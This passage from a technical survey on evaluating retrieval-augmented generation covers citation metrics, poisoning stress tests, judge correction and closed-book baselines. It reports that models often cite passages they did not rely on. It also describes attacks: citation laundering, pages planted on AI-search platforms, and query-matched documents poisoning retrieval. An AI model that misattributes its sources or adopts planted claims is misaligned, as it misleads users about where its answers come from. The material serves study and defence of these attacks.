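Passage 1 supports the first claim and passage 2 supports the third. The museum chunk supports neither of the claims that cite it. Two of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 1/2. Two of the three claims have support, so recall is 2/3. If the assistant had left the second claim uncited, precision would have risen to 2/3 and recall would have stayed the same.

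The visitor asked only about the birthplace, and that is the claim with the bad citation. Both scores weight every claim equally, so citations for facts already in the question can raise the average. Wallat and colleagues warn about this problem.

The accuracy score depends only on whether the reply contains "Copenhagen", not on the bracketed numbers. Changing the second claim's citation from [3] to [2] would raise precision to 3/4 and recall to 1 but leave accuracy unchanged. Neither precision nor recall would show whether the assistant got the birthplace from the biography or from its training.

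### Audits of citation support

The organisers of a 2026 competition on scientific questions supplied ten documents per question, some of them irrelevant. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, compared a simple pipeline built on Gemma 4 31B with two stronger models that read all ten documents in full. A language model judge split each answer into claims and checked them against the documents.

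| System | Cited documents that were relevant | Claims supported by any of the ten | Claims supported by the cited ones | Relevance of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.904 | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.756 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.528 | 0.646 |

GPT-5.5's answers were the most relevant and the closest to the organisers' reference answers, but they had the least support from their own citations. About 14% of its claims had support only in a document it hadn't cited, and 44% had no support in any of the ten documents. Those claims may still be true. Michaels and Johnson conclude that the model answered mostly from its training. The evidence for this is limited because the test had only 47 questions and a single, uncalibrated judge.

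The organisers' own citation score measures only whether a cited document is relevant to the question. Claude Opus 4.7 got a perfect score, although its cited documents supported barely half of its claims. A system can evidently cite relevant documents without taking its claims from them.

Audits differ widely in how often they find that citations support the claims attached to them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another in which the best system reached 65% on citation quality. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical research questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to papers that exist. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was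 the wrong paper in 15.9%. Counting partial support would raise the support rate to 84%, so audits may disagree partly because some are stricter than others. The audit also found no detectable link between citing a wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded.

Citations can also get lost when the software agents in a deep-research system pass notes to one another. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's sentences against the material that agent had received. In Nvidia's AI-Q, one of the three systems they tested, they traced 84.7% of the citation-recall errors in final reports to the main agent, which assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims its material did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, where the material supported the claim but the agent relied on uncited notes, dropped the citation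 or kept only some of the sources needed. Telling the main agent to avoid uncited information and giving it original excerpts instead of rewritten notes raised citation recall by 5% without making the reports worse.

### Testing whether the answerer used the passage

The four copied words in the Joker example come from a test that Wallat and colleagues devised. The experimenter takes a few words from a cited claim, adds them to a passage the model did not cite for that claim, and asks the question again. The original evidence stays in the context, so a model that cites the passage it relied on should still cite the original. In their experiment, Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random and 57% when it was a relevant one that the model had left uncited. These rates cover only the replies that repeated the original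 statement.

Khan and Bhuyan added a control in which they ran the same context without the copied words, then subtracted the rate at which the model still cited that passage. In one version of the test, they added the words only to passages that the model had already cited for something else, so the citation rate without the added words was 100%. With the words added, the model cited those passages in 79–90% of the new replies, so this high rate does not show that the added words caused the citations.

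In the main test, which used relevant but uncited passages, the copied words moved about 14% of citations on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on a set of web texts. The earlier study's figure was 57%, but its models, copied text and scoring were all different, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

These rates do not estimate how many citations are unfaithful. The model could have recalled an answer and then matched it to the right passage, so a citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalised. A moved citation may also be weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because the altered passage contains the claim's words after the copying and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this explanation for moved citations but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

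They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than that model, and one was 3 points worse on the web texts. The test could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search. The result makes sense because a reward for the final answer, like an end-to-end score, doesn't penalize wrong citations.

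van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the moment it produced the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that citing is partly separate from answering. Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, with almost no effect on the answers.

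On 6,808 harder questions from HotpotQA, the unmodified model answered 55% correctly but cited exactly the required documents in 0.1% of replies. Only four replies had both a correct answer and correct citations. Some of the failures were formatting errors, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number, so the true rate of correct citation is higher.

### Citations when retrieval gets worse

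If a damaged search supplies less evidence, citations should get worse even when answers do not. An early experiment, in *Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023), tested whether citations get worse with less evidence. ChatGPT answered biographical questions from a *knowledge graph*, a database of single facts such as "Artemisia Gentileschi, place of birth, Rome", and cited these facts in its answers. Citation recall is defined differently in this study, as the share of the facts needed for a question that the model correctly cited.

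Li and colleagues began with perfect retrieval and replaced another 20% of the graphs with irrelevant ones at each step, until only 20% were correct. Citation recall fell almost linearly, dropping from 57.1% to 42.5% at the first step. The decline is largely unavoidable because the model can't cite a fact it never received.

Li and colleagues published no answer scores for those runs, so the experiment does not show that answers held up while citations got worse. Their text-quality scores come from the ordinary set-up, where retrieval accuracy was about 76%, and cover coherence, consistency with the supplied facts, fluency and relevance. None of these directly measures whether an answer is true. The eight newer models that Do and colleagues tested allow a rough comparison. For those models, a 20-point loss of retrieval success would lower answer accuracy by 5 to 8 points, while the first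 20-point step in the 2023 experiment lowered citation recall by nearly 15. The models, questions and scores all differ, so this only suggests that citations are the more sensitive measure.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed up to three of the facts each question required. Citation recall fell from 57.1% to 20.4%, but citation "correctness", which measures whether cited facts exist in the graph the model received, fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. A team that checked only whether citations were real would have seen almost no damage.

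### A false claim credited to an innocent source

An attacker can exploit a mismatch between the source a model uses and the source it cites. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) studies an attack called *citation laundering*, in which an attacker who controls one retrieved source uses it to make the model give a false answer and credit that answer to a different, trustworthy source. In the library, the assistant would take "Malmö" from the planted article and cite Utzon's real biography. A librarian who opened the biography would find "Copenhagen" and might conclude that the assistant had misread it. The accuracy score would show the wrong answer, but the planted article could stay in the collection.

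Besides the attack success rate, Guo reports *target citation*, the share of replies that cite the innocent source, and *citation laundering*, the share that cite it and contain the attacker's answer. Each question came with three sources, one controlled by the attacker, and the evidence for the correct answer stayed in the context. One control left the attacker's source unaltered, and another shuffled its words. The table gives results for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 100 questions.

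| Attacker's source | Attack success | Target citation | Citation laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Words shuffled | 1% | 29% | 0% |
| False text (main attack) | 68% | 25% | 13% |

The attack changed the model's answers far more than its citations. The model cited the innocent source equally often with and without the attack. If wrong answers and citations of that source were unrelated, about 17% of replies would have both, but only 13% did. Much of the laundering on this model may therefore come from the model citing sources as it usually does, even when its answer is false.

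Even 13% overstates how often the model used one source and credited another. Guo removed each source in turn and measured how much the answer changed. The attacker's source was the most influential in only five of the 13 laundered replies. In seven, the cited source was the most influential, even though it did not contain the false answer.

The same attack produced laundering rates from 0% to 64% on six models. Guo concludes that models which cite more readily are more vulnerable. The model with the lowest rate fits this, since it hardly ever cites in the standard format, but the others fit less well. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the innocent source more often than Gemma 4 did (60% of replies versus 36%), yet its laundering rate was much lower (9% versus 64%).

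Checking whether cited sources supported their claims was not a workable defence. A language model doing this check rejected the citations in 11 of the 13 laundered replies, but also in 29 of 49 replies from the run without an attack. It also reads only the cited source, so it can't identify where the false claim came from.

Guo's alternative tests whether the credited source mattered. The system runs the question again with each source removed and measures the influence of source $i$ as

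$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big),$$

where $S$ is the full set of sources and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the model's probabilities for the words of the answer with and without the source, ignoring the citation markers. If the reply cites source $b$, the *causal citation gap* is

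$$\max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b.$$

The gap is zero if the cited source had the most influence. If the gap exceeds a threshold set on clean replies, the system removes the most influential source and answers again.

On the model in the table, this defence caught six of the 13 laundered replies and wrongly flagged 15% of the other replies with citations. Laundering fell from 13% to 7%, and accuracy on clean questions stayed at 46%. An attacker who knew about the defence could still achieve a laundering rate of 12%. The defence was much less useful on models that cite more readily, because their ordinary citations had large gaps. A threshold high enough to pass those citations caught no laundered replies, and a threshold of zero wrongly flagged 28–45% of replies.

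The gap also compares sources only with each other. If the assistant produces "Copenhagen" from its training, removing any one passage changes little, so every $\Delta_i$ is small and the gap is small too, even though the cited passage did not matter. Copies of a fact in several passages cause a similar problem, because removing one copy leaves the others in place.

### Planted pages on public search platforms

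Commercial AI-search platforms don't let outsiders remove sources, but researchers can publish pages and observe the effects. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) first collected 17,211 citations from ten platforms in March 2026. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the platform. The researchers then chose 22 often-cited publishing sites to test, and 15 had low or moderate barriers for new accounts.

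In April, Liu and colleagues published articles about a concept they had invented, and eight of the ten platforms cited one within seven days. They included distinctive phrases and figures in the articles so they could tell whether a reply had used the content. The table covers replies from the day a platform first cited one of the articles.

| Platform | Replies | Cited a planted article | Repeated its distinctive content |
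|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| All eight | 205 | 63% | 32% |

Perplexity cited a planted article in 13 replies without repeating any of the distinctive content, though it may have used other parts of the articles. A citation of a planted page shows only that the page reached the system, not that the answer adopted its claims. On an opinion question that was already widely discussed, 19% of replies cited a planted article and 4% repeated its content. That is about one repeat for every five replies with a citation, compared with one for every two for the invented concept.

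Counting citations can also miss pages that influenced an answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, together with logs of the search results behind the replies. It traced a non-trivial share of claims to pages that the search had returned but the reply never cited. A planted page could influence an answer in the same way without being cited.

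## Scoring the retrieval stage on its own

A tester can score the whole list of retrieved passages before the answering model writes anything, whereas the reply and its citations show only part of that list. These scores don't depend on the model's parametric knowledge, so that knowledge can't mask retrieval damage in them. The tester needs to know which passages are gold evidence and, in a poisoning test, which documents are planted.

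### Scores for a ten-item list

Suppose the library's search returns ten passages for the question about Utzon's birthplace, and an attacker has planted two articles that give Malmö:

| Rank | Passage | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Article giving Malmö | Planted |
| 2 | Sydney Opera House | Gold |
| 3 | Another article giving Malmö | Planted |
| 4 | A museum in Aalborg | Other |
| 5 | Danish furniture | Other |
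| 6 | Utzon's biography | Gold |
| 7–10 | Other architects | Other |

Let $T_k$ be the top $k$ passages, $R$ the gold passages and $A$ the planted ones. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* uses three yes-or-no scores, which in slightly simplified form are

$$H = \mathbf{1}[T_k \cap R \neq \varnothing], \qquad E = \mathbf{1}[T_k \cap A \neq \varnothing], \qquad S = H(1-E).$$

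For each question, $H$ is *evidence availability*, $E$ is *poison exposure*, and $S$ is *safe retrieval*. $H$ is 1 if the list contains any gold passage. $S$ is 1 only if the list contains a gold passage and no planted document. Averaging each score over all questions gives a rate.

For nDCG, the gold passages at ranks 2 and 6 contribute $1/\log_2 3 + 1/\log_2 7 \approx 0.99$. The best possible order would give 1.63, so nDCG@10 is 0.61.

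| Score | Top ten | Top five | Top ten without planted articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| nDCG | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Evidence availability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrieval success | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison exposure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe retrieval | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The planted articles leave recall@10 unchanged but lower nDCG from 0.88 to 0.61. But if the answerer receives only five passages, it does not get the biography. The scores should therefore cover the passages the answerer receives after any packing.

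Evidence availability and retrieval success differ on the top five because this question needs two passages. Metric names in published work don't always make clear which of these measures is meant. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026), for example, uses "recall" for the share of questions with any gold source in the results and "completeness" for the share with all of them.

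The choice of metric can change which retriever looks best. Von Däniken and colleagues tested retrieval on HotpotQA, where every question needs two paragraphs. Hybrid retrieval, which combines word matching with embeddings, found at least one of the two for 77% of questions, compared with 74% for word matching alone. But hybrid retrieval found both for 20.7% of questions, and word matching for 21.8%.

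### Five planted documents per query

The stress test applied these scores to 623 queries from two BEIR collections, SciFact (scientific claims) and NFCorpus (medical information). For each query in turn, the experimenters added five documents written to match it. These five documents made up at most 0.14% of the collection. The table gives results for the top ten passages from a hybrid retriever.

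| Collection | Planted documents | nDCG | Recall | Evidence availability | Poison exposure | Safe retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | None | 0.465 | 0.649 | 0.663 | 0 | 0.663 |
| SciFact | Five | 0.183 | 0.530 | 0.547 | 1.000 | 0 |
| NFCorpus | None | 0.267 | 0.129 | 0.622 | 0 | 0.622 |
| NFCorpus | Five | 0.160 | 0.099 | 0.551 | 0.910 | 0.006 |

On SciFact, nDCG fell by 61% and safe retrieval fell to zero, but evidence availability fell by only 12 points. Most of the gold documents that search had found were still in the top ten, below the planted ones.

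On SciFact, a single planted document per query raised poison exposure to 100% and reduced safe retrieval to zero, so neither score could get any worse. Going from one planted document to five still lowered evidence availability from 0.647 to 0.547 and nDCG from 0.328 to 0.183.

The experimenters also sorted the attacked queries into four groups:

| Top ten contains | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
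| Evidence and planted documents | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Evidence only | 0% | 0.6% |
| Planted documents only | 45.3% | 36.5% |
| Neither | 0% | 8.4% |

Evidence availability, poison exposure and safe retrieval can all be calculated from this table, but the first two alone are not enough to reconstruct it. On NFCorpus, evidence availability of 55.1% and poison exposure of 91.0% are consistent with any safe retrieval rate from 0 to 9%.

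Dahal and Xiong's results suggest that a planted passage does less harm when the gold evidence is also retrieved, but a safe retrieval rate of zero on SciFact doesn't distinguish queries with that evidence from queries without it.

The table also shows how much of the missing evidence is due to ordinary search failure. About 34% of SciFact queries had no evidence in the top ten before the attack, and 45.3% had none afterwards, so the planted documents account for only about a quarter of the queries left without evidence.

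A better retriever did not keep the planted documents out. BGE-small, a dense retriever, had a much higher nDCG on clean SciFact (0.713), but its exposure under attack was also 100%. Reranking the hybrid results for variety raised nDCG under attack from 0.183 to 0.234 without lowering exposure. A team that tracked only nDCG would see this as a partial recovery.

Filtering can harm the ranking more than the attack does. One filter rejected documents whose wording matched the query almost completely, which removed all the planted documents from both collections, SciFact and NFCorpus. Without an attack, the filter lowered nDCG only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus to 0.134, which is lower than the 0.160 that the unfiltered system scored there under attack.

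Testers should also count retrieved documents that were planted for other queries. When the experimenters added the planted documents for all queries to NFCorpus together, one retriever returned a document planted for the query being tested 80.5% of the time, and a document planted for any query 96.6% of the time.

### Gold labels that miss evidence

All of these scores except poison exposure depend on the gold labels, which are rarely complete. For large collections, annotators often judge only the top results from a few search systems, a method called pooling. As *Re:CAP* (2026) notes, every unjudged document then counts as irrelevant. A new retriever therefore gets no credit for finding a good passage that the older systems missed.

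*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) measured how often this happens. They ran four retrievers on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations and kept the top five documents. A language model, phi-4, then judged whether those documents supported the reference answer. For contexts without a gold document, the last column gives the share that really lacked the answer, leaving out those that partly supported it.

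| Retriever | nDCG@10 | Contexts with no gold document | Of these, contained the answer | Really lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, latest question only | 0.183 | 72% | 28% | 68% |
| Word matching, whole conversation | 0.438 | 35% | 45% | 44% |
| Word matching, expanded queries | 0.550 | 23% | 68% | 18% |
| Expanded queries and embeddings | 0.591 | 18% | 72% | 10% |

A missing gold document usually meant missing evidence with the weakest retriever, but with the strongest it was a false alarm about nine times out of ten. The answer was often in a neighbouring chunk of the gold page or in one of the benchmark's deliberately misleading near-miss documents.

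Phi-4 may have been too lenient, but two other checks support the trend. Claude Opus 5.5 judged a sample without seeing the labels, and the last column's figure, recalculated from its judgments, fell from 70% to 21%. On a second benchmark, with gold labels from human annotators, phi-4's figure fell from 72% to 50%.

Incomplete labels can make masking look more common than it is, because a correct answer based on an unlabelled passage is counted as following a failed search. For example, Kochergin and Konovalov had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer from the contexts that the third retriever found. Where phi-4 judged that the evidence was actually missing, the model answered 30% of the questions correctly. Including the contexts that contained the answer but had no gold label raises the figure to about 59%, so using the gold labels to identify failed searches would roughly double $A_0$, the measured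 accuracy after a failed search.

Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging each retrieved context by its content, using models from more than one family. They also suggest first testing each judge on passages retrieved for unrelated conversations. Phi-4 accepted 4% of these, but one smaller model accepted 31%. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) instead updates its gold labels when scoring turns up good evidence that the labels omit.

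### Correcting an automated judge

A judge that reads the passages can make mistakes. Von Däniken and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge whether five retrieved passages were enough to answer each HotpotQA question. With hybrid retrieval, it accepted 77% of the contexts that contained both gold paragraphs (its *true-positive rate*, TPR) and 19% of the rest (its *false-positive rate*, FPR). Its judgments gave a retrieval success rate of 31%, compared with 21% under the gold labels.

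Out of 1,000 questions, retrieval succeeds on about 207, and the judge accepts 159 of those. It also accepts 151 of the 793 failures, which brings the total to 310. Nearly half of the successes it reports are therefore false. In general,

$$\text{observed} = s\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

and solving for the true success rate $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{\text{observed} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.31 - 0.19}{0.77 - 0.19} \approx 0.21.$$

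This correction is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning its TPR is higher than its FPR. The close match here does not independently test the method, because the error rates come from the same questions.

The judge also understates changes in retrieval success. Since TPR minus FPR is 0.58, a 20-point fall would look like a fall of less than 12 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of about 45%.

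The correction makes the estimate less certain. If the judge labels a very large number of questions, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive comes down to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}) \approx \frac{(1-s)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})/m_0 + s^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})/m_1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2},$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of human-labelled questions on which retrieval failed and succeeded. Suppose a team has human labels for 200 random questions and uses them to measure the judge's error rates. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 9.5 points, however many more questions the judge labels. Ignoring the judge and counting successes among the 200 gives a margin of about 5.6 points.

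Better statistical methods combine human and judge labels, but a weak judge still adds little. When von Däniken and colleagues added 5,000 judge-labelled questions to 200 human-labelled ones, the 95% interval for policy adherence (answering correctly with the evidence and abstaining without it) narrowed only from 0.094 to 0.080, and the average error barely changed.

A judge's error rates also may not carry over from one system to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied judges that grade answers. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models can make the worse one look better, with apparently high confidence.

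Poisoning could shift the error rates in the same way, since a false passage can make a context look sufficient. Planted articles could then push the biography out of the results without lowering the judged success rate, and a correction based on clean passages would not fix this error.

The 21% figure depends on the gold labels being correct, but von Däniken and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't show whether one of the two paragraphs would have been enough. Some of the judge's false positives may therefore be contexts that did contain the answer.

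### Spending labels on retrieval or on answers

Human labels are expensive, so von Däniken and colleagues tested which extra labels help most. They started with 100 HotpotQA questions labeled for both retrieval and the answer, then added up to 500 questions with one or both labels. String matching detected abstentions at no cost.

The best choice depended on what they wanted to estimate. With 500 extra labels for Qwen3.5, the 95% intervals had these widths:

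| Extra labels | Policy adherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 0.105 | 0.150 |
| Answers only | 0.132 | 0.075 |

Answer labels work better for accuracy because they measure it directly. Retrieval labels work better for policy adherence because, once the tester knows whether the model abstained, they usually show whether it behaved as intended. The model should abstain if retrieval failed and answer correctly if it succeeded, so the tester needs to check the answer only when retrieval succeeded and the model replied. An answer label alone shows whether the model followed the policy only when the reply was wrong, since a correct reply may or may not have been based on retrieved evidence.

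von Däniken and colleagues found that labelling both was a safe default. Measuring masking requires both on the same question in any case. Where a test set has reference answers, software can mark the replies almost for free, which leaves the human effort for checking what search returned.

### When better retrieval does not improve the answers

One objection to scoring retrieval separately is that users care about answers, and better retrieval does not always improve them. Muthyam varied the number of retrieved chunks on 500 questions and recorded where each error arose. A *retrieval failure* means that no chunk from the right source was retrieved. A *packing failure* means that the answer did not reach the prompt. A *generation failure* means that the answer was in the prompt but the model still got the question wrong. The first three columns of percentages follow from the published averages,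 and the last gives the smallest share of generation failures consistent with those averages.

| Chunks retrieved | Source not retrieved | Answer not in prompt | Wrong reply | Wrong with the answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.4% | 30.1% | 54.5% | at least 24.4% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 25.1% | 51.9% | at least 26.8% |
| 4 | 19.3% | 22.2% | 59.2% | at least 37.0% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.4% | 63.3% | at least 42.9% |

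With five chunks instead of two, the prompt contained the answer more often, but the model also made more mistakes. A team that saw only the wrong replies might blame the search, even though it had improved. Packing the chunks into the prompt caused few of the errors, since the share of questions without the answer in the prompt was only about 3 to 4 percentage points higher than the share without the right source.

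The decline may not occur in current systems. The model that answered the questions was FLAN-T5-base, which is small and old. The prompt put the question after the passages, and the software cut off anything beyond 512 tokens, so part of the question may sometimes have been removed when the context was long.

Splitting and filtering the text before the search lost the answers to 23 of the 500 questions with 80-token chunks, compared with 3 with 140-token chunks. Without a separate check for this, a team would count these as search failures and might waste time tuning the retriever.

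*Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) tested the objection with stronger models. It gave retrieval credit only for relevant passages that also contained evidence for the answer. This changed the top-ranked search system on four of five benchmarks, so the stricter score affects which system a team would choose.

They then used 11 search systems and 18 topics to test whether the stricter score leads to better answers. For each group of topics, they picked the system that scored best on the other topics and had Gemma3-27B write answers from its results. With an ordinary prompt, choosing by the stricter score instead of the usual one changed answer quality by −0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.062 to 0.050). There was a clear gain only with a prompt that encouraged the model to cover more distinct facts, where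 quality rose by 0.058 and the interval excluded zero.

The two retrieval scores also failed to predict answer quality on a new topic. All 60 linear models that Ghosh and colleagues fitted did worse than always predicting the average.

Even directly improving the evidence did not clearly improve the answers. Ghosh and colleagues filtered the passages to favour those with evidence for the answer, and human annotators confirmed that the filter worked in the intended direction. Compared with random filtering, the answers scored 0.029 higher when Qwen3-30B graded them, but no higher when Claude Sonnet 5 did. With only 18 topics, a small benefit would be hard to confirm or rule out.

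Ghosh and colleagues conclude that a score needs testing for the decision it will support. A team choosing a retriever to improve its answers should compare the resulting answers on questions it did not use to make the choice. A team looking for damage should instead compare the same retrieval stage with its own earlier results. If the library's search stops returning Utzon's biography, something has broken, even if the assistant still says "Copenhagen". Such masking is possible because retrieval scores don't always predict answer quality, and it is much of the reason to score retrieval separately.

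### Coverage in long reports

Retrieval scores can be more informative about long reports, which have to cover many facts. *Beyond Relevance*, by Samuel, Martin and colleagues, breaks each topic into *nuggets*, single pieces of information that a good report should include. *Subtopic recall* is the share of nuggets found anywhere in the retrieved documents. A related score, *α-nDCG*, gives less credit for a nugget that a higher-ranked document already contains, so five documents that all name Utzon as the architect score only slightly higher than one such document would.

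Samuel and colleagues tested 15 combinations of retriever and reranker in four report-writing systems. The table gives the correlation, on 19 complex topics, between each retrieval score and the share of nuggets that the reports covered with a suitable citation.

| Report-writing system | α-nDCG | Subtopic recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.49 | 0.59 |
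| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Samuel and colleagues conclude that retrieval scores are a good early indicator of coverage, at least for simple systems. This contradicts the result from Ghosh and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because finding a correlation across 15 combinations, some with much weaker search than others, is easier than predicting the quality of individual answers on a new topic. The number of queries isn't the whole explanation, because Bullet List had the strongest correlation with α-nDCG (0.87) on a second set, which had simpler questions.

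Samuel and colleagues scored each retriever on the original query, but LangGraph writes new queries to fill the gaps it detects, so it can make up for a poor first search. Its reports could therefore have depended on retrieval despite the weak correlation. For a system like this, the score should cover all the passages the agent has collected when it stops searching. The results of the first search are still worth recording because they can show that the retriever has got worse and the agent is compensating.

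Coverage can also come from the answering model's training. Samuel and colleagues had a model use retrieved videos to write articles about well-known events from 2015 to 2023. The articles covered 87–91% of the required information with all ten retrieval set-ups. Better retrieval scores went with slightly lower coverage, though the articles tended to be more accurate. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew about the events and used the videos mainly to check its facts.

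## Controlled tests that take away the answerer's help

A tester who suspects that a model already knew the answers, as in Samuel and colleagues' video test, can check by asking the same questions with different passages or with none. Most such tests change only the context and keep the question, model and scoring the same. Others change the instruction or the facts themselves.

### No passages

The simplest test is the closed-book run, in which the model answers without retrieved documents, so a correct answer has to come from memory or a guess. The result depends heavily on the instruction in the prompt.

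In *From Crawled to Published*, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026) tested a design for the web in which publishers run their own search services, with GPT-5 mini as the answerer. They also ran the model closed-book with two different instructions. In one run, they left the context empty but kept the ordinary instruction, which forbids using internal knowledge. In the other, they told the model to answer from its own knowledge or say that it didn't know. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two rows cover 50 questions each, and the others cover 100 each.

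| Questions | No passages, ordinary instruction | No passages, told to use memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One figure from a company filing (LOONG, level 1) | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| Comparison of several companies (LOONG, level 2) | 0 | 6 | 63 |
| Wikipedia trivia (KILT-HotpotQA) | 0 | 67 | 86 |
| Web puzzles with many clues (BrowseComp+) | 0 | 0 | 79 |

A team that ran only the first version would conclude that memory contributed to none of these scores. In the second version, the model could answer two thirds of the Wikipedia questions from memory and almost none of the others. On the Wikipedia questions, retrieval produced between 19 and 33 correct answers that the model did not give from memory.

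Closed-book scores from different studies are hard to compare because the prompts differ. Chen and colleagues allowed "don't know" answers. Yigit-Sert told the model to use only its own knowledge and did not mention declining. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for agents that reason over long contexts, told models to abstain unless they were confident, and stricter wording like this makes a model look less knowledgeable.

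*RECON* had three models try all 1,604 questions closed-book, then dropped the 190 that at least two answered correctly. This filter makes retrieval failures easier to see in the final score. But memory helps less on the remaining questions than it would in ordinary use, so the score may exaggerate how much a fault would hurt users.

A filter also goes out of date when the answerer changes. GPT-5 mini got none of the 100 BrowseComp+ questions right from memory, but *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4 without any tools on BrowseComp, the benchmark those questions come from. Search added 49.4 points to that score. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score and gained only 28.5 points from search. A team therefore has to get its closed-book result from the model it uses.

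### Guesses among named candidates

A low closed-book score does not prove that the correct answers came from the documents. The LOONG comparisons ask, for example, which of several named companies had the highest revenue. Chen and colleagues' system answered 17 of the 50 correctly without retrieving all the evidence. It probably did not remember the figures, since it got only three right closed-book.

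In 12 of the 17 cases, the winning company's name appeared in the retrieved text, mostly without the figure that made it the winner. In the other five, even the name was missing, and the model seems to have picked one of the companies listed in the question. Chen and colleagues warn that a correct answer to such a question does not show that the system had the underlying figures.

The closed-book run probably understates how well guessing works, because the model could say that it didn't know. A typical comparison drew on three filings, so a random pick among them would be right a third of the time, far more often than 6%. To measure guessing, a tester should require a choice in the closed-book run or calculate the chance rate from the number of candidates.

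### Gold evidence only

The tester switches off the search and gives the answerer the labelled evidence instead. If accuracy rises sharply, the answerer can use the right evidence when it has it. If accuracy stays low, better search probably won't help much.

In *MemTrace*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the test on assistants that store facts about a user over many conversations. They began with 120 hard questions in three groups. The assistants' average accuracy ranged from 0% to 34% across the groups. Given the gold evidence, GPT-4o mini answered 80–85% correctly, so most of the questions were answerable.

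They then took 300 questions and checked whether a simple embedding search could find the conversation containing the evidence:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Search did not find the conversation | 21 |
| Search found it, but the assistant had answered wrongly | 220 |
| Search found it, and the assistant had answered correctly | 59 |

Long and colleagues repeated the comparison for 13 systems. Supplying the gold evidence raised accuracy from zero to between 80.4% and 83.9% on the questions that each system had missed even though the search found the conversation. They conclude that the main problem is using evidence, since failures to use it were about ten times as common as failures to reach it.

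The test only partly supports that conclusion. The simple search stood in for the assistants' own retrieval, so a conversation could count as reached even if the assistant never retrieved it. An assistant that found the right conversation might also have passed on the wrong part of it. In both cases the answerer would lack the evidence, and supplying it would correct the answer, but the fault would lie in retrieval. Long and colleagues accept that finding the conversation is a weak condition and that the ratio depends on the retriever. A cleaner test would record the exact text the answerer received and check whether it contained the evidence.

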